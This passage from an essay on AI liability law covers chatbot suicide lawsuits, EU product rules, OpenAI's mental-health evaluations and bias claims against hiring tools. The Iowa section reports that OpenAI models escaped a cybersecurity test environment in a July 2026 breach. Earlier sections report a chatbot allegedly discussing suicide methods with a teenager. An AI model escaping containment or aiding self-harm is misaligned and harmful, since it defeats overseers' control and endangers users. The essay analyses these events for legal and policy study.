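Under the consumer expectations test, the family would argue that no ordinary parent expects a fictional character to keep flirting with a child who talks about dying. The plaintiffs in *Raine v. OpenAI*, another suit over a suicide, argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The developer might reply that the public has no settled expectations of such a new technology. Its internal tests would matter less under this test than what it told customers. Garcia, for example, alleged that Character.AI was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024, and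 such a rating would make a parent's trust in it look reasonable.

The risk-utility test depends much more on measurement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chatbot has 10 million conversations a month, and that in 2,000 of them the user is at real risk of suicide. In testing, the safeguard catches 90% of those conversations and wrongly interrupts 0.5% of the rest. Each month it would then step in for about 1,800 people in danger and interrupt about 50,000 others, or 28 needless interruptions for every useful one. But a jury could easily find the chatbot defective without the safeguard, because an interruption takes only a few seconds of a user's time and a missed message could lead to a death. If the safeguard caught only 5% of the dangerous conversations, there would be 500 needless interruptions for every useful one, and the developer would have a better argument for leaving it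 out.

Somebody has to run the test to learn these percentages, so it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof. Where the family has to show a feasible alternative, it needs an expert who can build or borrow a safeguard and measure it, perhaps without access to the developer's model. This is much easier if a competitor already uses such a safeguard. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer that never measured the safeguard would have little evidence to show the jury. The California rule therefore gives developers a stronger reason to test safer designs before release, and to keep the results for any they reject.

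### What a maker should have known

A product with a reasonable design can still be defective if the maker didn't warn of its dangers. In most states, the duty to warn covers dangers the maker knew of or should have known of. Courts treat a company as knowing what reasonable inquiry would have revealed, which lawyers call constructive knowledge.

The classic case is *Borel v. Fibreboard*, which a federal appeals court decided under Texas law in 1973. Clarence Borel had worked with asbestos insulation from 1936 until 1969, when lung disease disabled him. The manufacturers argued that for most of that time they couldn't have foreseen the danger to insulation workers. The court upheld the verdict against them. It held a manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert, so a manufacturer must keep up with scientific research and test its own product, and must do more research when the dangers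 are greater. There was evidence that none of the manufacturers had ever tested how their insulation affected the workers who installed it.

An expert in chatbots would know the published research on them. Garcia's complaint describes Google employees warning that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's text, because people tend to read strings of words as somebody's meaningful communication. That reason comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues that any developer could have read. Under *Borel*, a company couldn't excuse itself by saying that nobody on its staff had read it.

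The Restatement (Third) takes the same approach to testing, and treats a seller as knowing what reasonable testing would reveal. Massachusetts adopted a similar rule in 1998, in a case about breast implants. In the worked example's terms, these rules make it careless to release a product without a reasonable test, so a developer gains nothing by staying ignorant of a flaw that such a test would have found. But tests run in good faith can still miss a danger, as Anthropic's did with Hacker-Opus. A developer has no constructive knowledge of a danger that no reasonable test could have found.

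Some claims require actual rather than constructive knowledge. Garcia accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies, so she had to allege that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing. The Florida district court found that she had. She alleged that Google's internal reports had revealed defects in LaMDA, the model on which she believed Character.AI was built, and that several employees had researched its dangers to users. The law professor Eric Goldman objects in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge couldn't consider any evidence of what Google did to correct the problems after 2021. He is right about how a motion to dismiss works, and this explains why companies worry about their own research. A plaintiff can cite a report of a danger in the complaint, but the court can't consider evidence that the company fixed the problem until later in the case.

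A plaintiff also has to show that a warning would have made a difference. In Florida, someone who didn't read the label can't claim that it left something out. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and the judge accepted this for the time being, without requiring her to show that she usually heeded warnings. A vague notice that chatbots make mistakes might not have changed what she did, but a developer that has measured how often its characters encourage self-harm can write a more useful warning.

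### Why skipping a test is seldom a claim of its own

Many courts don't accept failure to test as a separate claim. They treat testing as part of the duty to design a product and warn about it with reasonable care, because skipping a test harms people only if it leads to a dangerous design or a missing warning. Plaintiffs still allege inadequate testing, as in the twelve ChatGPT cases described in National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

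It is also hard to prove what a missing test would have found. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare* (1999), another breast implant case, a California appeals court refused to hold a company liable for not carrying out long-term tests, because nobody knew what the results would have been.

This seems right as a rule about compensation. Failing to test a chatbot for racial bias is no reason to make its developer pay for a suicide. The rule needn't weaken the incentive to test, either, because a developer can expect to pay more for skipping a test that is more likely to find a serious flaw. But the plaintiff has to show what a test the company never ran would have found. That may be easier for AI than for implants. Nobody can go back and follow a group of patients for ten years, but an expert can test an old chatbot today if the developer has kept the model, its instructions and its filters.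 If the developer has kept only the latest version, the plaintiff faces much the same difficulty as in *Valentine*.

A missing test can still increase what a developer pays once the plaintiff has proved a defect. Rinkerman lists the kinds of product cases in which courts have awarded punitive damages, including those where the company knew of an increased risk and failed to conduct adequate safety studies. Because this rule is aimed at companies that ignore a known risk, it has less effect on those that never looked for risks.

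### Is it enough to test as much as everyone else?

In negligence cases, following industry custom is evidence of reasonable care but usually isn't a complete defense. In the leading case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. Working radios would have let the crews hear the weather reports and seek shelter. Few tug operators supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still found the tugs unseaworthy, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Similarly, even if a developer shows that it ran the same evaluations as its rivals, a jury can conclude that they all tested too little.

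In strict liability cases, the jury is supposed to judge the product and not the company's conduct, and states disagree about whether it may hear evidence of industry custom. California's Supreme Court allows such evidence for some purposes. In a 2023 case about a mobile scaffold, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude evidence of compliance with industry standards.

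A developer's efforts to find and reduce errors can persuade a judge even when the law doesn't make them a formal defense. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after a journalist received a ChatGPT response falsely claiming that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, partly because Walters hadn't shown negligence, given OpenAI's work to reduce such errors and its warnings to users. The journalist hadn't believed the claim, though, and a court might look harder at the quality of a developer's error reduction work if somebody had died.

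### Causation and the acts of other people

When someone dies by suicide or shoots another person, defendants argue that the person's own decision, not the chatbot, caused the harm. They may also argue that they had no duty to prevent it. In Florida, a duty to prevent a suicide usually depends on physical custody, and Garcia conceded that Character Technologies never had custody of her son. The judge found a duty on the broader ground that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk. In support, she cited the many allegations that they knew about the app's dangers.

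According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI denies that it could have known of the Florida State gunman's plans or that it owed anyone a warning that might have stopped the attack. It also argues that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information. Safety evaluations could matter because courts often ask whether misuse was foreseeable. If a developer's uplift study showed that a model helps people do something dangerous, the developer would struggle to call that general kind of misuse unforeseeable, though the study wouldn't reveal a particular user's plans.

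Politicians may settle this question before the courts do. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* reports that a White House framework advises states against holding developers liable when other people use their models to break the law. If states followed that advice, developers would face much less legal risk for failing to test for criminal misuse, but they would still have a reason to test for harm to their own users.

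### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. It protects a social network, for example, from most suits over its users' posts. A chatbot composes its own replies, so its developer will find it harder to argue that they are somebody else's information. Courts haven't settled whether Section 230 protects chatbot developers, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* notes that the *Garcia* ruling didn't address the question. Courts disagree even about whether it protects algorithms that choose which posts to show. The law firm Quinn Emanuel cites *Patterson v. Meta*, in which a New York appeals court held in 2025 that recommendation algorithms remain protected editorial functions.

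The First Amendment's protection of free speech could be a bigger obstacle. Character Technologies argued that it barred all of Garcia's claims, just as it had barred earlier suits over music, films and video games. The judge agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared its characters with those in video games without explaining how they were alike. She also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful.

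The free-speech group FIRE calls this analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The criticism has some force, because the judge had just accepted that listeners have rights of their own, and a reader can get ideas from a text whether or not a person chose the words. But she postponed the question and in July 2025 refused to let the defendants appeal immediately, so the settlement left it unanswered. In the Florida State litigation, a victim's widow is now arguing that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

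Recent rulings on social media favor plaintiffs who challenge a product's features. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* reports that a court refused to set aside Meta's defeat at trial because the Supreme Court's main decision on content moderation hadn't dealt with harm from design features. Meta expects to win on appeal. In August 2026 a federal judge in California told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms predicting what will interest a user aren't protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. Neither ruling settles whether a sentence written by a chatbot is protected.

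### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has settled some of these questions through legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Member states must write the new rules into national law, and injured people sue in national courts.

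The directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the preamble, information such as the content of e-books is not a product, so European lawyers may argue over whether chatbot replies count as products, much as Garcia's and Google's lawyers did.

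Individuals can claim under the directive for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. Discrimination alone isn't covered, so a job applicant can't use the directive against the vendor of a biased résumé filter.

Liability doesn't depend on fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts are to consider, among other things, how people will foreseeably use the product, the needs of the group it is meant for, and its ability to keep learning after release. A developer also remains liable, as long as the product is under its control, for defects caused by its own updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. The developer therefore has a reason to repeat its tests whenever it changes a model.

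The disclosure rules are a larger change in Europe than they would be in America, where discovery is already broad. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its safety evaluations. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

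Courts must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Once a defect is established, they must presume that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its causal link to the injury, even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the link is likely. This last presumption seems written with AI in mind. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

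Suppose a family in France sues over the companion chatbot without the safeguard. If the developer tested the chatbot and withholds the report, it faces a presumption of defect. A developer that never tested has no report to withhold, so it avoids that penalty. But the family can still present the conversations, argue that nobody outside the company could explain why the model produced them, and ask the court to presume what the family cannot prove. The developer would then need evidence that its chatbot was safe, and it would have very little without tests.

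The developer isn't liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, although member states can remove this defense in some cases. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice held that, for the same defense in the old directive, the relevant knowledge includes the most advanced in existence, whatever the industry's usual practice, provided that it was accessible. This is stricter than the American rule on reasonable testing, because a developer can't defend itself by showing that the necessary test was unusual or too expensive. It probably could defend itself if only a rival knew how to find the flaw and had kept the method secret.

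## Have lawsuits over chatbots changed what developers test?

The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide are the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether liability leads AI developers to test more. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024. On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) described it as the first suit of its kind against the company. OpenAI publishes safety scores for its models, so outsiders can compare its tests from before and after the suit. The tests did change, but it is much harder to tell whether the lawsuit was the reason.

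### What the families allege about testing

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, and died on April 11, 2025. His parents' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that by the time he died he was sending it hundreds of messages a day, and that the model, GPT-4o, discussed suicide methods with him and offered to draft his suicide note.

The Raines first criticize OpenAI for testing GPT-4o too quickly. They allege that OpenAI had planned to release the model later in 2024, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, moved the launch up to May 13, the day before a Google event. They also allege that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned evaluation into one week.

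The complaint attributes the one-week figure to unnamed "reports", and nobody has proved it in court. Later suits repeat it, including the *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) and the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026). But those two complaints use almost the same words, so the repetition doesn't corroborate the claim.

Even if the figure is right, it isn't clear what a longer test would have found. The employees who reportedly called the process "squeezed" belonged to OpenAI's preparedness team, which the complaint itself says evaluates catastrophic risks. Another month of testing whether GPT-4o could help someone build a weapon might have revealed nothing about how it treats a suicidal teenager. The Raines therefore face the same difficulty as the plaintiff in *Valentine*, who couldn't show what the missing tests would have found. They may do better to stress that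 Adam died eleven months after the launch, which gave OpenAI time to run many more tests.

The Raines' second criticism is that OpenAI evaluated GPT-4o almost entirely with isolated prompts, although it had designed the product for long conversations. They cite GPT-4o's scores on two sets of tests, which OpenAI published when it released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. According to the complaint, each test in the older set ended after the model answered one harmful question. GPT-4o scored 100% on that set's requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% on the newer set, which consists of conversations with several exchanges.

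OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) partly supports them. It describes the newer set as "highly multiturn", unlike the older one, and says the older set no longer usefully measures progress. But OpenAI also deliberately made the newer set harder, so the fall from 100% to 73.5% reflects both longer conversations and tougher questions. The card also doesn't list the tests OpenAI ran before releasing GPT-4o fifteen months earlier.

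### What OpenAI denies and what it concedes

OpenAI denied responsibility for the death and said that ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint had quoted Adam's chats selectively and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. The post doesn't address how long OpenAI tested GPT-4o.

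OpenAI has conceded more about long conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the day the Raines sued, it acknowledged that safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

The Raines treat this as an admission that OpenAI had known of the flaw and hidden it. The post shows that OpenAI knew by August 2025, but the company wrote only that it had learned this "over time". If OpenAI knew before April 2025, the Raines have a much stronger claim that it failed to warn them, and perhaps a claim for punitive damages.

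The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental health crises after May 2024. They allege this "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet show firsthand. They will need OpenAI's internal records to prove it.

### Where the cases stand

Those records may take a while to emerge. In February 2026, a judge combined the Raines' suit with eleven others as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). The order also paused all twelve cases until another judge took over, and until then nobody could ask the court to settle a discovery dispute.

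By August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing the ChatGPT cases and had approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft was also a defendant by then. Lawyers filed four more suits in October and expect them to join the proceeding. OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software-based service", as National Law Review notes, so the parties will probably argue over whether it is a product before a jury hears about how OpenAI tested it.

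The Character.AI cases, including Garcia's, settled in January 2026. Outsiders don't have the terms, so they can't tell whether Character.AI or Google promised to test anything. If Character.AI's ban on minors works, the company has less need to test how its characters talk to minors, but more need to test whether its age check keeps minors out.

State governments have also sued more recently. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. The state attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings (Fischer, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*). On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with eight separate suits, which share lawyers and long identical passages.

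According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge in the October suits is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about the safety of its products. A state can pursue this charge without proving that a particular conversation caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases. Inadequate testing helps to show that OpenAI had no good basis for its claims. A developer could respond by doing more testing or by making more modest claims about safety.

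### OpenAI's tests before and after the Raines sued

When the Raines sued, OpenAI was already using conversations with several exchanges to test whether its models would give self-harm instructions. It had introduced these tests with an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. It also measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The GPT-5 system card included no test of how the model treats someone who is delusional or emotionally dependent on it, but OpenAI said in it that it was researching both problems, was consulting clinicians about how to measure them and expected to publish more soon.

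On October 27, 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced one test for emotional reliance and another, called "mental health", for conversations with users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI stated that neither test had been available when it launched the August version of GPT-5, which suggests that the tests were new and not just newly published.

On the same day, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) made both tests standard for future releases. It also described a new set of especially long and difficult conversations, on which OpenAI estimated its latest models were more than 95% reliable.

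In its standard tests, OpenAI gives the model a prewritten conversation and grades only the model's final reply. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant in 2026, OpenAI added tests with simulated users, in which a program plays a person in distress and reacts to what the model writes, and a grader checks every reply. These tests are closer to what allegedly happened to Adam Raine, because the model's earlier answers can make the conversation worse.

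In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) described further tests, in which warning signs build up over a long conversation or across several separate ones. The company reported that safe responses to suicide and self-harm had improved by 50% in long conversations. It didn't give the starting rate, which could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) included the company's first published set of tests for users under 18. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeated those tests and reported gains on conversations in which usually no single message reveals that the user may intend harm.

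The table gives the percentage of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies. Each row compares two models that OpenAI scored in the same document.

| Test | When OpenAI introduced it | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm instructions, prewritten conversation | Before the Raines sued | 80.5% (GPT-5, August 2025) | 89.0% (GPT-5, October 2025) |
| Emotional reliance, prewritten conversation | October 2025 | 50.7% (GPT-5, August 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-5, October 2025) |
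| Mental health, prewritten conversation | October 2025 | 27.3% (GPT-5, August 2025) | 92.6% (GPT-5, October 2025) |
| Self-harm, simulated user | Before GPT-5.3 Instant | 96.7% (GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026) | 90.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026) |
| Emotional reliance, simulated user | Before GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.9% (GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026) | 96.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026) |
| Mental health, simulated user | Before GPT-5.3 Instant | 99.1% (GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026) | 98.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026) |
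| Eating disorders, user under 18 | August 2026 | 63.5% (GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026) | 80.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026) |
| Self-harm, user under 18 | August 2026 | 97.7% (GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026) | 98.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026) |

### How much did safety improve?

The jump from 27.3% to 92.6% on mental health probably overstates the improvement, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. For example, two equally safe models might each mishandle 10% of sensitive conversations, with their failures unrelated. On a test built only from conversations that the first model mishandled, the first model would score 0% and the second about 90%.

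Other measurements show a smaller improvement. The test scores imply that bad replies fell by about 90% between August and October, but OpenAI estimated a fall of 65% in real conversations. Clinicians who rated replies to difficult mental health conversations found 39% fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. That is a comparison with a different model, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, all three measurements improved, so the October model was probably safer.

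The new tests also exposed a weakness in a model that people were already using. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) reported that GPT-5 Thinking, a version that reasons before it answers, scored 46.6% on the mental health test. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 68.4% and its successor, GPT-5.2 Thinking, scored 91.5%. Finding the weakness was useful, whatever prompted OpenAI to create the test.

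Scores from different documents are hard to compare. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 50.7% on emotional reliance in the October document and 68.8% in the November one. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change, but outsiders can't check what changed. The programmer Simon Willison complained that the company gave "vanishingly little detail" about the tests' contents beyond the category names.

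A bad score doesn't necessarily stop a release either. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's policies in 9.9% of its replies, three times the rate of the model it replaced. OpenAI called the worsening statistically significant but released the model because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. That may have been reasonable, since the simulated users are deliberately difficult. But if the model harms someone, the family's lawyers will have access to the score, which OpenAI published on its website.

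### Was it the lawsuits?

OpenAI had announced its work on emotional dependence and distress 19 days before the Raines sued, so it would probably have introduced some test of emotional reliance without their lawsuit. It also had other reasons to worry, because it had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o in spring 2025 for being too sycophantic, and journalists had reported that some users became paranoid or suicidal after long conversations.

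But a simple comparison of OpenAI's tests before and after the Raines' suit could underestimate the effect of liability, because some of the work OpenAI announced in August 2025 may have been a response to the risk of being sued. Garcia had sued Character.AI ten months before OpenAI published the GPT-5 system card, and in May 2025 a judge had let most of her claims go ahead. OpenAI's lawyers could see that a similar suit against their own company was likely.

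Regulators were also applying pressure. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI, Character.AI and five other companies to explain, among other things, how they test their chatbots for harm to children. In October, California enacted SB 243, which requires companies that operate companion chatbots to have a protocol for dealing with suicidal users. OpenAI had updated its model ten days earlier, so the law was probably not the main cause of the update, though the company may have expected it to pass.

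Regulators are a more plausible cause of the tests for users under 18. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. The subpoena covered sycophancy and the treatment of minors, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI published its first tests for minors eight weeks later. But Florida had sued less than two weeks before the subpoena, so the dates can't separate the investigation's effect from the lawsuit's. Lawsuits also attract journalists and regulators, so the families' suits may have led to some of the pressure from both.

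OpenAI's own figures might have alarmed it even without outside pressure. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about a million people a week, based on the 700 million weekly users that the plaintiffs' lawyers cite. A company that cared about its users would want to know how its model responds to them, and some OpenAI employees clearly did care.

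The best evidence that the Raines' suit had an effect concerns long conversations. The Raines complained that OpenAI hadn't tested enough of these, and two months later the company announced a new test for them. OpenAI also moved up its post conceding that safeguards can weaken. It said it had planned to wait until its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" made it important to share more right away. By "cases" it meant people using ChatGPT in a crisis, not lawsuits, and the post didn't mention the Raines, but OpenAI published it on the day they sued.

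OpenAI says it works on safety independently of any litigation. That may be true, but a defendant would be unlikely to admit that it had neglected a test until it was sued. The suit probably sped up OpenAI's work on long conversations by some months, while the tests for delusions and emotional reliance would probably have come anyway. This judgment is based on dates and public statements, and internal planning documents could easily overturn it.

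A comparison with developers that had not been sued would help only partly. If those companies added the same tests at the same time, press coverage or shared research might explain the change. But they might equally have added the tests because they had read the Raines' complaint and wanted to avoid being sued themselves.

A suit's effect is easier to see when the company responds to a specific fact in it. In another case, a woman alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged the delusions of a man who was stalking her. OpenAI then said it had identified and suspended the relevant accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Suspending the accounts may have protected her, but it involved no new test.

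### Iowa's complaint about a test

Iowa's October suit includes a separate count over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. While the families argue that OpenAI tested too little, this count is about the danger of the testing itself. The dispute goes back to the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, when OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation.

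In early August, Iowa's attorney general led a coalition of 15 states in demanding an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In their letter, the states criticized the company for not confirming that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026). They also told OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the breach until it could show that it could run them safely (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

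A developer could meet that demand by testing its containment before it tests a dangerous model. It could also skip testing the model, which would be cheaper but would leave it knowing less about what the model can do.

In the GPT-6 Astra system card of September 3, OpenAI reported stricter controls on training and evaluations and said it had paused work that didn't comply with its new safeguards. Iowa sued six weeks later, so its suit can't have caused those changes. The states' August letter may have contributed, but OpenAI attributed the stricter controls to weaknesses that the breach had exposed.

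## Do discrimination suits lead companies to test for bias?

Most discrimination suits over AI screening claim disparate impact, which means that a practice hurts one protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it to. To prove this, plaintiffs have to test the tool for bias by comparing how it treats each group. The result comes much closer to deciding the case than a safety evaluation does in the chatbot cases, where the evaluation is mainly evidence of how careful the developer was. A company can run this kind of bias test itself before anyone sues.

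### How a disparate impact claim works

The Supreme Court recognized disparate-impact claims in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, and Congress wrote them into Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, in 1991. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes a significantly unequal effect. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if that defense succeeds, the plaintiff can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would meet its needs.

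Suppose a screening tool passes 50 of 100 younger applicants and 30 of 100 older ones. The older applicants' pass rate is 0.6 times the younger applicants' rate, which fails the four-fifths (0.8) check in the 1978 federal guidelines. Those guidelines don't formally cover age, but testers can use the same check for it.

Chance can also produce a gap, so statisticians compare the gap with its standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance alone. Here 40% of all applicants pass, so the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/100 + 1/100)), or about 6.9 percentage points. The 20-point gap is about 2.9 standard errors. A tool that treated both groups alike would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time, and courts often treat a gap of two or three standard errors as significant.

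If the tool had instead passed 5 of 10 younger applicants and 3 of 10 older ones, the ratio would still be 0.6, but the gap would be only 0.9 standard errors. A fair tool would produce a gap at least that large about half the time, so the result is weak evidence of bias.

When there are many applicants, a disparity can be statistically significant even if the ratio of pass rates looks acceptable. If 100,000 people in each group applied and the tool passed 50% of the younger and 48% of the older, the ratio would be 0.96, but the gap would be about nine standard errors. A vendor that checked only the ratio would miss a disparity that a plaintiff's statistician could easily detect, though a court might consider a two-point gap too small to matter.

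At the second step, the employer needs evidence that the tool picks people who do the job better. This usually requires a validation study, such as one comparing applicants' scores with their later performance at work. An employer that bought the tool to save time may not have such a study, and the vendor may not have one either.

The third step requires a search for alternatives. Suppose the tool marks people down for gaps in their work history, and that without this rule it would pass 46 of the younger applicants and 41 of the older ones, a ratio of 0.89. If the people picked without the rule would do the job just as well, the employer would struggle to justify keeping it. Someone has to build and test a version without the rule to find this out.

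In federal age discrimination cases, an employer can defend a practice that hurts older applicants by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age, even if a less harmful practice was available. Under a 2012 regulation, one consideration in judging this defense is how far the employer assessed the practice's effect on older workers, so testing can still help the employer.

The timing of a company's tests also matters. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven had discriminated by race when it threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters. White candidates had outperformed minority candidates, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Court left employers free to consider an exam's effects on different racial groups while designing it. A vendor that tests its tool before release can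 therefore change it with less legal risk than an employer that finds a disparity after real applicants have received their scores.

### Who is liable for a vendor's tool?

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading case on AI hiring tools. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none. Some of the rejections allegedly came within hours, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*. The plaintiffs argue that an algorithm could have inferred his race from his degree, which is from Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

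Mobley's first difficulty was that the employers, not Workday, had rejected him. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could still be liable as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the traditional task of rejecting applicants to its software. According to the law firm Seyfarth, she contrasted the software with a spreadsheet, to which employers delegate no such responsibility. Without the agent theory, all the legal risk would fall on employers, who usually can't examine the tool as the vendor can.

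Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. A summary of the ruling by Midpage (2024), a legal research service, lists a Supreme Court precedent under which knowing about an unequal effect doesn't prove intent. This could make testing for bias less legally risky for a company than testing for physical harm. Title VII allows punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, so a report of a disparity shouldn't by itself lead to punitive damages the way a report of a known danger can in a product liability case.

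In May 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants over 40 to join a collective action on the age claim. In her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), she reasoned that they all shared the question of whether Workday's AI recommendations have a disparate impact on people over 40. Workday objected that employers can switch the features off or ignore them, and that the effect would vary between employers. Lin answered that statistics can prove the net effect of a single policy even if some employers show no disparity. A vendor that tests its tool with only a few customers may therefore miss the net effect across all of them, which is what matters in court.

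The order also left open what counts as a recommendation, which anyone testing for bias has to decide. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, rates an applicant's fit for a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", and Lin left the parties to work out where to draw the line. In an invented example, 20 of 100 younger applicants score "strong" and another 30 "good", while 10 of 100 older applicants score "strong" and another 36 "good". The ratio of the older group's recommendation rate to the younger group's is 0.5 if only "strong" counts, which fails the four-fifths check, and 0.92 if "good" counts too, which passes.

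Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, claim disparate impact. Lin rejected this in March 2026. Two federal appeals courts, in Atlanta and Chicago, have accepted the argument in other cases, so it is stronger than the employment lawyer Heather Bussing suggests in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, which dismisses it as sketchy and cites decades of contrary rulings. Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, but Workday may be able to overturn the age claim later. Vendors deciding how much to spend on age testing therefore can't be sure that rejected applicants will keep the right to bring disparate impact claims everywhere.

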